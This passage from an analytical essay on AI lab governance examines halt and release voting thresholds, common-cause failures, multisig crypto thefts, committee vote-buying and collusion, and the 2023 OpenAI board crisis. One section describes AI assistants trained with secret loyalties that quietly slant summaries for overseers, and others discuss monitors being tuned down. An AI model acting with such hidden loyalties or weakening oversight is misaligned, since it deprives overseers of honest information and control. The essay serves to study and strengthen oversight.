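The power to lift a halt deserves as much attention, since a corrupt overseer who cannot prevent one may be able to end it. 凤凰网's report does not identify who can restart a job that Control Room has stopped. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a restart rule for a different system, which monitors long-running models during internal use. That system can pause a session and alert the user, who may resume it if the alarm was false. This is convenient for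 everyday work, but it lets one person lift the halt, and that person probably wants the job finished. For a frontier training run, a restart should need at least as many approvals as the original start, including some from people outside the team.

### Always and never

Governments faced a harsher version of this problem with nuclear weapons. In *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), the political scientist Peter Feaver described the "always/never" dilemma, in which leaders want weapons that always work when they give a lawful order and never work otherwise. A lock that prevents an unauthorised launch can also prevent an authorised one, for example if the code does not arrive.

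The United States answered this question differently for different nuclear weapons. In the 1960s it began fitting coded locks to those stationed in Europe to prevent unauthorised use, since terrorists or an ally's soldiers might seize them. For decades it left such locks off its submarine missiles, partly so that a submarine that lost contact with Washington in a war could still launch.

A release should never happen without proper approval, and a halt should always work when somebody needs it. Because these demands mostly apply to different acts, a lab can set a high threshold for releasing a model and a low one for stopping it. This makes the lab's problem easier in one respect than that of a general, who had to meet both demands with the same bomb.

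The rules for releasing and stopping a model are no longer separate if a halt can last indefinitely. Suppose four of five overseers must approve a release, but any one of them can stop the model afterwards for as long as they like. An overseer who voted against the release can then stop the model, so release effectively requires unanimous approval. The chance that corrupt overseers can block a good model rises from 2.3% to 23%.

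### One deputy's veto

The parliament of the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth had such a rule for more than a century. Under the liberum veto, a single deputy could end a session by objecting, which voided all the laws the session had passed. In 1652 a deputy named Władysław Siciński refused to let a session run past its time limit, and others soon followed his example. During the reign of Augustus III, from 1733 to 1763, only one session passed any laws.

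Foreign powers, including Russia and Prussia, found the veto useful because they had to bribe only one deputy. The size of the chamber made this easier. With about 170 deputies, even a 1% chance of corruption in each gives an 82% chance that at least one is corrupt (assuming independence, as before). The same calculation applies to a lab that gives a stop button to 170 employees, and a competitor might well pay to delay a rival's release.

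The Poles eventually found a way round the veto by forming confederations, sworn leagues of nobles whose parliaments decided by majority, and they moved important business to these parliaments. One of them passed the constitution of 1791, which abolished the veto. By then Poland's neighbours had taken some of its territory, and by 1795 they had divided up the rest.

A lab could escape its stop rule more quietly. A team tired of interruptions might classify its work as something the rule does not cover, which OpenAI's plan to extend Control Room beyond frontier jobs would partly prevent. Managers can also make the monitors less sensitive. OpenAI says the first safeguards for its long-running model were deliberately conservative, and it has since tuned them to interrupt less often "without weakening the safeguards". Fewer false alarms are an improvement, but a lab under commercial pressure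 would give the same explanation if its monitors were missing more real problems.

Retaliation has the opposite effect to bribery, since it makes overseers too slow to stop a model. Someone who halts a profitable model may lose a promotion or their seat. Suppose all five overseers see a real danger, but fear leaves each only a 30% chance of speaking up. The model is then halted 16% of the time if the rule requires three of them to speak up, and 83% of the time if it requires only one. These figures assume that the overseers decide independently, which would be optimistic for five people with the same boss. Still, a low threshold for stopping a model helps when overseers are afraid as well as when they are absent.

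### Halts that expire

A time limit keeps most of these benefits while making the veto much less valuable to a briber. Suppose a release takes four votes out of five, any one overseer can stop the model for 72 hours, and after that two must agree to keep it stopped. One corrupt overseer can then delay the lab by three days. Stopping a good model for longer takes two corrupt overseers, and the chance that two or more of the five are corrupt is 2.3%.

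Renewing a halt takes two votes, the same number that can block a release. If renewal took three, a model could keep running even though two overseers who could have blocked its release opposed it. If renewal took only one, a single overseer could keep a model halted indefinitely, much as a single deputy could block the Polish parliament. The right number depends on the release rule, so a lab that releases models on three votes out of five should require three to renew a halt.

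The lab would also have to stop an overseer from ordering a new halt every 72 hours. It could allow each overseer one solo halt per model and require a second signature for any further halt unless new evidence appears. Someone other than the overseer requesting the halt should judge whether the evidence is new.

If a halt expires unless the overseers renew it, a dangerous run might restart simply because they could not meet over a long weekend. The lab could instead keep the run stopped until four of the five overseers vote to resume it. When all five vote, this gives the same result as requiring two votes to renew the halt, but an absence now counts as a vote to stop. However, one corrupt overseer and one absent colleague can then keep a good run idle. That seems acceptable for a training run, but less so for a public service that hospitals or power companies use.

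A short halt is more useful when the overseer who calls it gives a reason. The other overseers can check a specific claim, such as a suspicious transfer of data, within 72 hours, but they can do little with "I have concerns". A bribed overseer can invent a plausible reason once, but doing so repeatedly leaves a record of claims that failed when checked. Honest overseers will also make some claims that fail, since false alarms are common even among careful people in Bostrom and colleagues' model. If the lab punishes every unnecessary halt, its overseers will learn to wait until they are certain, so it should judge them on the evidence they had when they stopped the run.

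## What happens when overseers fail together or collude?

If each member of a five-person committee independently has a 5% chance of being compromised, the risk that compromised members can force a majority decision is about 0.12%. Adding a 1% chance of an event that compromises all five at once, such as a forged test report that they all believe, raises that risk to about 1.1%. That is nearly ten times as high, and almost all of it comes from the shared event.

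The shared event affects halts even more. If any one of the five overseers can stop a run, the event raises the chance that corruption prevents a needed halt from 1 in 3.2 million to about 1 in 100.

### One cause, five failures

Engineers call this a common-cause failure. A plant with two emergency pumps can lose both to a flood, or to a technician who fits the same wrong part to each. In 1975 the reliability engineer Karl Fleming proposed the beta-factor model, a simple way to calculate the effect. It divides each component's failures into those that happen independently and those whose cause disables every component. β is the fraction of failures in the second group.

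If each of n overseers has a probability Q of being compromised, the shared cause accounts for βQ and separate causes for (1 − β)Q. The probability that at least k are compromised is then roughly βQ plus the binomial probability of at least k compromises among n overseers, each with probability (1 − β)Q. The table applies this formula with Q = 5%.

| Approvals needed | Risk of capture, β = 0 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.2 |
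|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 0.73% | 1.09% | 1.46% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.58% | 1.06% |
| 5 of 9 | 0.003% | 0.50% | 1.00% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 0.50% | 1.00% |

If overseers fail independently, going from five to nine makes capture about 35 times less likely. If a fifth of failures have a shared cause, the same change reduces the risk by only about 5%. Requiring all five overseers to agree barely helps either, because a shared cause compromises all of them at once. Adding members or raising the threshold cannot bring the risk below βQ, the chance of a shared failure, so a lab that has reached that floor should reduce β, the fraction of failures that are shared.

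The table also shows how many independent overseers a committee is equivalent to. With β at 0.2, five overseers are riskier than three fully independent ones (1.06% against 0.73%), so they are equivalent to fewer than three. Statisticians have a related formula for honest errors. If the errors of any two members have a correlation of ρ, averaging the opinions of n members is equivalent to averaging n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent opinions. At a correlation of 0.2, five members are equivalent to 2.8 independent ones and nine to 3.5, and even a very large committee is equivalent to no more than five.

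Engineers estimate β for pumps and valves from decades of failure records, and values up to about 0.1 are common. Nobody has such records for directors or safety committees, so the 0.2 used here is a guess, and it may be generous for some labs.

### What a lab's overseers share

When overseers fail together, often the same person appointed them. A chief executive who picks every member of a release committee doesn't need to bribe them, because he can choose people who already agree with him and they know he can replace them. Directors who sit on two of a lab's boards create a similar link between groups that should check each other.

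Overseers may also all hold shares in the lab. Suppose each of five overseers has $10 million in shares, and delaying a release would cut the share price by 5%. A delay would then cost each of them $500,000. All five would have the same incentive to vote against it at the same time, even if nobody had bribed them, and that incentive would be strongest when the release mattered most to the company.

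Most committees also depend on a single evaluation report, which makes that report the easiest thing to corrupt. AI assistants are the newest shared cause of failure. Overseers who ask the same model to summarise a long safety report may all miss the same passage, for the reason He and Yu gave about validators that are copies of one model. At an AI lab, the assistant is probably the lab's own and may be closely related to the model under review. An attacker who could alter the assistant's instructions could influence every overseer who relies on it.

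A lab can account for shared failures and collusion by counting the events that might sway overseers instead of the overseers themselves. It lists everyone each event would reach, then looks for the fewest events that together reach k people, where k is the capture number in the rules. If k is three but one report reaches all five members of a committee, the answer is one. This is the adversary structure that Hirt and Maurer used, described from the attacker's side.

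### Nine keys and one phished employee

Many cryptocurrency companies protect money with k-of-n rules, and thieves have put this way of counting to the test. The Vietnamese company Sky Mavis built Ronin, a blockchain (a shared ledger kept by many computers), for its video game Axie Infinity. Nine computers called validators guarded the players' funds, and a withdrawal needed signatures from five. On paper, the rule tolerated four compromised validators.

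Sky Mavis ran four of the nine validators itself. Ronin's *Back to Building* describes how an attacker tricked one employee, used that person's access to enter the company's systems, and took control of all four. The fifth signature came from a validator run by a separate body, the Axie DAO. In November 2021, when Sky Mavis was struggling with a rush of users, the Axie DAO had let the company sign certain transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission.

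On 23 March 2022 the attacker used it to get the fifth signature and withdrew 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a digital coin pegged to the dollar. Together they were worth around $625 million, according to Trend Micro's *Hacker Steals Over $600M in Crypto From Axie Infinity’s Ronin Network* (2022). Sky Mavis noticed six days later, after a user could not withdraw 5,000 ether.

The capture number was five when counting validators, two when counting organisations, and one when the permissions in force were taken into account. Anyone who checked only the voting rule would have concluded that it was five.

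Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) explains that Sky Mavis had chosen a threshold of five because some validators lagged behind the rest, so a higher threshold might have delayed honest withdrawals. After the theft, Sky Mavis raised the threshold to eight. The new threshold would have stopped this attacker, but it also cut the blocking number from five to two, so the number of compromised validators the rule tolerates fell from four to one. Sky Mavis also planned to expand to 21 validators within three months, and eventually to more than 100. Adding validators helps if different people run them. If Sky Mavis had run eleven of the 21 on the same systems, one phished employee could again have given an attacker a majority.

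### Three signers and one false screen

Hackers robbed Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, without needing to steal any keys. Bybit kept much of its ether in a "cold" wallet, whose keys stay offline, and moving funds required at least three signatures. The signers used a web application from an outside supplier, Safe. Investigators found that the hackers had added malicious code to the application after taking over a Safe developer's computer, as The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* reported.

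*In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) reconstructs what the code did on 21 February 2025. The code behaved normally for everyone except Bybit's signers. When a signer approved what looked like a routine internal transfer, the code substituted a different transaction and collected the signature on that. It then restored the original details, so the next signer also saw a routine transfer. The transaction they had actually signed replaced the program controlling the wallet with one belonging to the hackers, who drained more than $1.4 billion, including 401,347 ether.

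The signers' only chance to notice the attack was on their signing devices, which received the real transaction. But its important part was a string of code that few people can read, and it didn't look very unusual because Bybit had made a similar transaction in January. The signers approved it without checking the full details on the device, according to an analyst quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*.

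Bybit's rule had a capture number of three, but the thieves got the signatures without bribing anyone, by showing the signers a false screen. The same screen would have fooled ten signers if the rule had required ten. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) recommends that signers use a separate, secure computer to check that the transaction's digital fingerprint matches the one on the signing device. Rivas and colleagues suggest a service that tests each transaction against fixed policies, which would not depend on anyone's attention. A release committee could do the equivalent by having one member check the raw test results on a system that the people who wrote the summary do not control.

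### A larger theft in 2026

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance in the biggest cryptocurrency theft ever (Deutscher 2026, *Hackers steal $6.3B from Binance in biggest-ever crypto heist*). The theft is less informative about voting thresholds than those from Ronin and Bybit, because the hackers attacked the service that signs withdrawals instead of collecting approvals from people. In its first statement, *Security Incident Update*, Binance said it had found no evidence that any private key had leaked.

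The way the hackers reached that service does illustrate shared causes. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) traces the breach to an engineer who was looking for a new job. After several interviews with a company that did not exist, he downloaded a coding test containing malware. On 20 October the hackers used his computer and an internal AI tool to take over the systems of two wallet developers. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a script against the signing service and emptied five wallets of 233 million XRP, another digital currency, within four minutes. An AI tool that several colleagues use can thus be a shared weakness even if the model itself is sound.

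Binance was also slow to stop the theft. Greig (2026), in *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft*, reports that the first transfers, worth almost $400 million, raised an alert. While staff investigated, another $1.4 billion in bitcoin left the exchange. The company said it lost valuable time because it had to devise procedures on the spot for revoking access. Everyone with the authority to halt the withdrawals may have been honest and awake, but they had no procedure ready for doing so.

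US agencies blame North Korean hackers for all three thefts. North Korea denies the Binance one.

### A bribe that costs almost nothing

Overseers can also fail together on purpose, for example by taking bribes. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2007) shows that bribing a committee may cost almost nothing, even though a briber needs more votes as the committee grows, such as three under a 3-of-5 rule. The main condition is that the briber can pay a different amount for a decisive vote than for any other.

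Suppose all five members oppose a release, and each would suffer $1 million in harm if it went ahead (figures chosen for this example). A briber offers each member $1.1 million for a decisive yes vote, meaning one without which the release would have failed, and $100 for any other yes vote. Each member then faces this choice:

| Yes votes among the other four | Result of voting no | Result of voting yes |
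|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 (release fails either way) | $0 | +$100 |
| 2 (this vote decides) | $0 | +$100,000 |
| 3 or 4 (release passes either way) | −$1,000,000 | −$999,900 |

Voting yes is better in every row, so a member who cares only about these sums votes yes whatever the others do. All five members reason this way, and the release passes by five votes to none. Because no single vote was decisive, the briber pays $500 in total, in return for which the members have accepted $5 million of harm.

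The trick works only if each member ignores the harm their vote might do to the other four. If the vote is decisive, the $1.1 million covers only that member's own loss. If it isn't, the member has no reason to refuse $100.

The members must believe that the briber has $3.3 million and would pay it, because that would be the bill if exactly three members voted yes, making all three decisive. A large company or a government could probably persuade them. The briber needs only four members, since four yes votes leave nobody decisive. The capture number is still three, but with a fourth vote the briber pays the other three almost nothing.

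The scheme costs more if members are troubled by voting for a dangerous release. If each member would need $50,000 to make up for casting that vote, even when it changes nothing, the briber has to pay that sum for a vote that isn't decisive. Four members would then cost about $200,000, still far below the $3 million or more for three votes bought outright. Dal Bó's analysis also covers voters who care about both their own votes and the outcome.

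A unanimity rule defeats this particular scheme. When all five must approve, every yes vote is decisive, so the briber owes each member $1.1 million. But under unanimity, someone who wants to block a good model can use the same trick. One no vote is enough to block the model, so if the briber gets two members to vote no, neither vote is decisive and the briber pays $200 in total.

Members might try to protect themselves by coordinating. *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* assumes they choose whichever pattern of votes gives the proposal the lowest chance of passing. The briber offers a flat payment for a yes vote. In an example with three members, two votes are enough to pass the proposal, and each member has a privately known loss between 0 and 1. The briber can guarantee success by paying each member slightly more than 8/27, or about 8/9 in total. Coordination therefore raises the price above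 zero, but bribing all three members still costs less than the total of 2 that two members would demand if each expected the largest possible loss.

No AI lab is known to have faced such an offer, and members who discussed it would at least realise that somebody was bribing the whole committee. But the argument undermines the common defence that a committee's size alone makes it expensive to bribe.

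### Deals between the checker and the checked

The people being overseen may also bribe an overseer. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986), the economist Jean Tirole studied an owner who hires a supervisor to report on a worker. The supervisor can't forge evidence, but if he finds some that the worker wants hidden, the worker may reward him for claiming he found none. At a lab, the board is the owner, the team that tests a model is the supervisor, and the team that built it is the worker.

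Tirole's owner can prevent the deal by paying the supervisor more for reporting bad news than the worker's bribe would be worth to the supervisor. Suppose a development team will share $10 million in bonuses if its model is released on time, and the testers have found a flaw. The developers could offer the testers up to $10 million to keep quiet. If half of that is lost in concealing the payment, the testers would receive $5 million, so a reward of just over $5 million for reporting the flaw would beat the bribe. Cutting the release bonus to $1 million would reduce the necessary reward to just over $500,000. Lowering bonuses for on-time release is therefore a safety measure, and probably a cheaper one than rewarding testers.

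Paying testers for bad news could encourage them to exaggerate it. Tirole's supervisor reports hard evidence, but a tester's claim that a model "may be deceptive" depends partly on judgement. A lab could pay only for flaws that a second team reproduces.

Favours can compromise overseers as effectively as money. A tester who expects to join the development team next year has a reason to be lenient now, and two engineers who approve each other's requests can end up trading leniency without discussing it.

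Another defence is to divide the supervisor's job. In *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (1999), Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort compared one regulator who sees everything about a firm with two who each see a part. Each of the two has less information to sell, and neither knows what the other has found. The firm also has to strike a separate deal with each, so the government spends less to prevent collusion.

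How well this works for a lab depends on how it divides the testing. If one team tests for cyberattacks and another for biological weapons, developers who want to hide a dangerous cyber result need to silence only the first team. If both teams test for both, the developers must silence both teams. The second arrangement is safer but costs about twice as much, and a lab in a hurry may object to the cost. The two teams could also collude, which is more likely if they have the same manager.

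### What the remedies cost

Dal Bó's scheme requires the briber to see individual votes. With a secret ballot, the briber can't tell whose vote was decisive, or even who took the money and voted no. Secrecy also protects overseers who are under threat. The lab should keep the count secret too, because a unanimous result, such as five to none, reveals every vote.

However, secrecy makes it harder to hold overseers responsible. A court or regulator can't tell a director who approved a series of reckless releases from one who opposed them all. The lab could publish written reasons without names, though colleagues on a small committee will guess who wrote them. Secret ballots suit votes on dismissing a powerful executive, where fear of retaliation is strong, but they seem a poor fit for signing off on test results, where somebody should be answerable for the check.

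Secret ballots also fail to prevent vote buying when the reward goes to the whole group. *Pivotal Patronage* (Smith and Bueno de Mesquita, 2009) describes political parties that promise benefits to whichever precinct gives them the most support, so they need to see only each precinct's total. An investor could likewise promise a lab a large contract if its board approves a release. Shares have the same effect without any promise, because a higher share price benefits every director who holds them, however they voted.

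Choosing overseers at random makes it hard to know whom to bribe. Suppose a release needs two approvals from a panel of three. If the panel is permanent, a briber who corrupts two members succeeds every time. Now suppose the lab instead draws the panel from a pool of fifteen after the proposal is final. A briber who has corrupted three of the fifteen gets a majority of the panel only 8% of the time, and would need to corrupt eight for better than even odds.

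A briber can resubmit a rejected proposal, though. With the same three bribed people in the pool, nine submissions give a better than even chance that at least one reaches a corrupt panel, so a lab would have to send a rejected proposal back to the same panel or limit resubmissions. It would also have to train and brief fifteen people instead of three, and each of them could leak what they learn. Whoever runs the draw becomes an overseer too. A false report would still deceive any panel.

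Rotating overseers makes it harder for collusion to develop slowly. No court will enforce a bribe, so the parties must trust each other, and trust usually rests on past favours and the expectation of more. An approver who leaves in six months has little time to exchange favours. But newcomers know less and depend more on what staff tell them. Short terms also give more power to whoever makes the appointments. A hostile appointer needs four years to get a majority on a seven-member board that fills one seat a year, but only one year if all seven terms last a year.

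Changing the keys rather than the people is no guarantee either. At Chainflip, a service for exchanging cryptocurrencies, 150 validators each held part of a signing key, at least 100 had to take part to use it, and the key changed every three days. A thief still took about $12 million in a transaction signed with that key, as White describes in *Chainflip loses $12 million to apparent key compromise*. Chainflip said it had found out how the key was exposed, but hadn't published the explanation. A single flaw that exposed the whole key seems much more likely than someone corrupting 100 separate validators within three days.

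Rewarding the first person to report a plot gives each conspirator a reason to betray the others. Competition authorities use this method against cartels by exempting the first member to confess from the fines that the others pay. It should work especially well against Dal Bó's scheme, because each member expects to receive only $100 and a lab could offer a reward of $1,000. The scheme also has to involve four people, so if each has a 20% chance of reporting the offer, it stays secret only 41% of the time.

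Large rewards can encourage false accusations, and a faction could use one to remove an inconvenient colleague. The lab would need evidence before paying, and reports would need to go to someone unlikely to be part of the plot. An outside lawyer or regulator is probably a better choice than the chief executive. Of these remedies, paying for the first report appears to give the most protection for its cost, but only if a plotter has made an offer that someone can report.

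### Loyalty that nobody has to buy

A director who is secretly loyal to one faction needs no payment, so outbidding the faction doesn't work, and a secret ballot makes the director's record harder to examine. This kind of corruption spreads slowly among people, though, because someone who wants three loyal members on a committee of five has to find and place three people, any of whom may later change their mind.

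AI could remove that difficulty. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that people seizing power have always needed the cooperation of many others, including soldiers and officials who can refuse. Replacing those people with AI systems would remove the chance that they will refuse. They also warn of AI systems with secret loyalties, which appear to serve their users or an institution while advancing one person's interests. A chief executive or a small group of insiders could build such a loyalty into a model, and the model might pass it on if it helped to train its successors.

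For an overseer, the danger starts well before any coup. Suppose all five members of a safety committee use the lab's assistant to prepare for meetings, and somebody has trained it to favour the chief executive. Without lying, it could put his arguments first, describe a serious test failure as a minor one, and take longer to find the email that contradicts him. The members would remain honest and might still disagree about small things, but all five would lean towards his view. Training the assistant once would have the same effect as appointing three loyal members, a majority of the committee.

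Davidson and colleagues recommend that labs audit their models for secret loyalties, secure the development process against tampering, and spread access to powerful systems among more people. These measures rely on auditors who don't depend on the model they audit. A committee can also easily protect itself by having its members use assistants from different companies, with at least one member reading the original documents unaided. Different assistants may still share some errors, but insiders at one company could no longer influence every member through an assistant.

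### When another overseer makes things worse

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear plants. The political scientist Scott Sagan (2004) objected in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that more guards could leave a plant less secure, and gave three reasons.

Sagan's "common-mode error" includes the possibility that a new guard is the threat. Each new guard is another armed person with access, and two of Indira Gandhi's bodyguards shot her in 1984. Similarly, when a lab gives another reviewer full access to a model's weights, it adds a person who could steal them.

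"Social shirking" means that people make less effort when others share the job. An overseer who knows that nobody else will check a 300-page evaluation might read it properly 80% of the time. If five overseers each expect a colleague to read it, and each does so only 20% of the time, the chance that at least one reads it is 67%, lower than with the single overseer. These figures are illustrative, not Sagan's.

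The third reason, "overcompensation", is that people take more risks when they feel protected. If a new layer of monitoring halves the danger of each experiment and the lab responds by running twice as many, it is no safer than before.

In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated a generic security system as it gained more guards. The results supported only two of the three hypotheses, one of which was common-mode error. A simulation can show that an effect follows from the model's assumptions, but it is weak evidence of how large the effect is at a real plant.

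The nuclear security scholar Matthew Bunn replied to Sagan in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004). For a lab, the right number of overseers depends on what each new person can do alone. Making each overseer answerable for a named part of the evaluation is a fairly simple remedy for shirking. The insider problem depends on the voting rule. Extra members make a majority committee harder to capture, as long as they fail independently. But if any one of the people with access can copy the weights alone, and each has a 5% chance of being compromised, going from five people to nine raises the chance that at least one is compromised from 23% to 37%.

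## Why did a valid board majority at OpenAI fail to hold in 2023?

OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023 with the votes of four of its six directors, the minimum needed. There is no sign that anyone had bribed them. Four days later, the board agreed to take him back.

Much of what happened in between came out under oath, in depositions and at a trial in spring 2026. Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, had sued the company for abandoning its charitable mission. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the judge dismissed his claims. The case did not settle whether the board had been right about Altman.

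### Four votes and none to spare

Besides Altman, the board consisted of Greg Brockman, its chairman and OpenAI's president; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. The board governed the nonprofit that controlled the commercial company, and it answered to no shareholder (Confino, 2023).

OpenAI's original bylaws, attached to its *Initial Registration Form* (2017), allowed the board to dismiss an officer without cause. But a special board meeting required 48 hours' notice to every director, and a decision without a meeting required every director's written consent. As a director, Altman would have learned of the plan either way.

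However, the directors were also the corporation's only members, and a majority of the members could remove a director in writing without notice. Four directors could therefore remove Altman and Brockman from the board, then dismiss Altman by unanimous consent of the four who remained. This sequence is deduced from the original bylaws, which OpenAI may have amended by 2023, but it fits the known facts. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that all four signed a document ending Altman's employment on 16 November. OpenAI's announcement the next day (OpenAI, 2023) listed only those four as directors.

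Four directors could control OpenAI's six-member board, and three could block a decision. Altman and Brockman were both directors, so Altman needed only one more to side with him to keep his job. This is probably why the other directors discussed his removal in secret. In his October 2025 deposition, Sutskever said he had sent his evidence only to the three outside directors, in a disappearing email, because he expected Altman to find a way to stop the discussions if he learned of them. Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but it had not seemed feasible until several departures left a board whose majority was not obviously friendly to Altman.

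In a 52-page memo, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" (Piedmont Exedra, 2026). Toner testified that the decision had "no one single cause" and described a pattern that included resistance to oversight (Fortune, 2026). She had already said in 2024 that the board learned about ChatGPT on Twitter (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). Altman denied trying to deceive the directors and spoke of "misunderstandings" (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

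Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reported that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, testified that Altman told different people opposite things. If so, he was behaving like the traitorous commander in Lamport's story, and the executives compared messages, as the lieutenants do. But most of the memo's screenshots came from Murati, and Sutskever did not check her accounts with the other people involved. He said in his deposition that he had since learned how much first-hand knowledge matters. The outside directors also had complaints of their own, but much of the written case depended on one person, Murati, who would soon campaign for Altman's return.

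### From dismissal to return

Sutskever told Altman on a video call that he was fired, just before the public announcement, according to an account in 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026) that draws on a book by the journalist Karen Hao. In the announcement, the board accused Altman of not being "consistently candid" with it but gave no examples. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that he could not get clear answers from the directors either, Courthouse News reported. Meanwhile, the directors were hearing that Altman and Brockman were calling staff to say there had been "an evil coup", according to McCauley's testimony in The Mendocino Voice (2026).

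The board had made Murati interim chief executive, but she wanted Altman back. She testified that OpenAI was at risk of falling apart and that the board had not followed a trustworthy process (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). Toner said Murati showed no interest in telling her team that her own conversations with the directors had contributed to the decision to remove Altman. In Toner's view, Murati was waiting to see which side would prevail and didn't realize that her own position would determine the outcome.

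On 19 November the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch. He threatened to resign unless the directors gave him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*.

Microsoft, which invested a total of $13 billion in OpenAI and supplied its computing power, was preparing for OpenAI's collapse. By 18 November, Nadella had lawyers drawing up papers for a new business, and he offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow them. Microsoft estimated that the plan could cost nearly $25 billion, according to The American Bazaar.

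Witnesses disagreed about the effect of Microsoft's offer. Nadella said employees were already planning to leave and he wanted to keep them from going elsewhere. Toner said the offer made their threats to leave much more credible, according to *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026). Both may be right, because an employee who resigns alone gives up a salary, colleagues and access to enormous computers, and Microsoft was offering to replace all of these.

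Employees also had money at stake. A planned share sale, led by the venture fund Thrive Capital, would have valued OpenAI at $86 billion and let staff sell shares they could not otherwise trade. Altman's dismissal derailed the sale and his return revived it, according to Foley & Lardner (2024). Nobody can tell how many employees supported Altman for this reason, but almost all who held shares would have gained from his return.

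More than 750 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, by Field's count. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg story, reports over 700 out of about 770. Murati signed first, and Sutskever had signed by the morning of 20 November.

Sutskever had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way. He avoided the internet for most of the weekend and did not know at first about Microsoft's plan, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He testified that he changed sides because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI, and called his reversal "a Hail Mary". He owned shares but said in his deposition that he had not been worried about losing them.

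The board still had a majority against Altman after Sutskever changed sides. Four directors were left and three votes at a meeting were enough, so D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner could have kept Altman out. Under the original bylaws, they could also have removed Sutskever from the board.

But Microsoft's offer had changed what the directors would achieve by holding out. Sutskever recalled executives telling the board that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and Toner replying that its destruction could be consistent with its mission. A threat of mass resignation puts little pressure on a director who would accept that outcome. With Microsoft's offer, though, the work would continue under Altman at a company that no nonprofit board controlled. Toner testified that this "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the mission.

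The directors had discussed another option, a merger with Anthropic in which Anthropic's leaders would have taken charge of OpenAI, but by Sutskever's account the talks ended almost at once because of practical obstacles.

Under the settlement, Altman returned as chief executive but did not initially rejoin the board. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed and was joined by new directors Bret Taylor and Larry Summers. An outside law firm would review the dismissal. Nadella and his colleagues discussed 14 possible directors and vetoed at least two, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. Nadella described their input as suggestions, and Taylor testified that the outgoing board technically appointed its successors.

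### Who has to go along with a decision?

The capture number of four doesn't include the other people whose cooperation the decision needed to take effect. Those people have a blocking number too. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI needed at least half of its 770 employees to keep working. Then 386 refusals would have been enough to undo the dismissal, and the letter had nearly twice as many signatures. For computing, the blocking number was one, because OpenAI depended on Microsoft's machines. Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, recalled Nadella saying that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them".

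The employees, the investors and Microsoft had no votes on the board, but they could put pressure on its members without bribing them. Toner also said a company lawyer had tried to intimidate her (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*).

Some board decisions are less fragile than this one. Dismissing a popular chief executive threatens the person best placed to organise resistance, and in this case it also threatened a large payment to the staff. Postponing a release would probably provoke fewer resignations. Halting a training run requires only a few engineers to cooperate, or none if the stopping system is automatic.

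### Was this a healthy check?

On one reading, the staff and Microsoft corrected a board that had acted badly. The directors published an accusation without evidence, gave Altman no real chance to answer it, and could not satisfy the two people they chose to replace him. Sutskever, who had wanted Altman dismissed, later called the process rushed and the board inexperienced.

The outside review gives this reading some support. Stokel-Walker recounts that it attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the board had acted within its discretion, but Altman's conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI did not publish the full findings, and Zilis testified that she was troubled by how little the public learned about what had happened.

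Later testimony makes it harder to separate concerns about trust from concerns about safety. Murati said her concerns were "completely management related", while Sutskever's memo accused Altman of creating an environment unsuited to developing AI safely. The two kinds of concern also overlap, because a board that doubts its chief executive's word can hardly rely on what he tells it about safety.

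On the other reading, the board's power was nominal. It used its legal right to dismiss Altman, but people with no legal say reversed the result, and the company's largest investor then helped to choose the new directors. If a board can dismiss a chief executive only with the agreement of the staff and the main investor, it adds little protection when they have a conflict of interest.

The 750 signatures may carry no more information than a handful of independent opinions, because the employees' errors were correlated. They had seen little of the evidence, heard much of the same news from the same colleagues and faced the same loss if the share sale collapsed. Murati and Sutskever did know the evidence, so their signatures are more informative. But both said they were trying to prevent the company's collapse, which is a different judgement from whether Altman had been honest.

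An effective check should overturn bad dismissals more often than good ones. Here, the job offers, the share sale and the loyalty to Altman would have been much the same even if the whole memo had been accurate. The second reading therefore seems closer to the truth about the structure the directors worked in, though the case against their conduct is strong. "Nominal" goes slightly too far, since the directors obtained a review, kept Altman off the board for some months and kept one of their own on it.

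### What might have made the decision hold?

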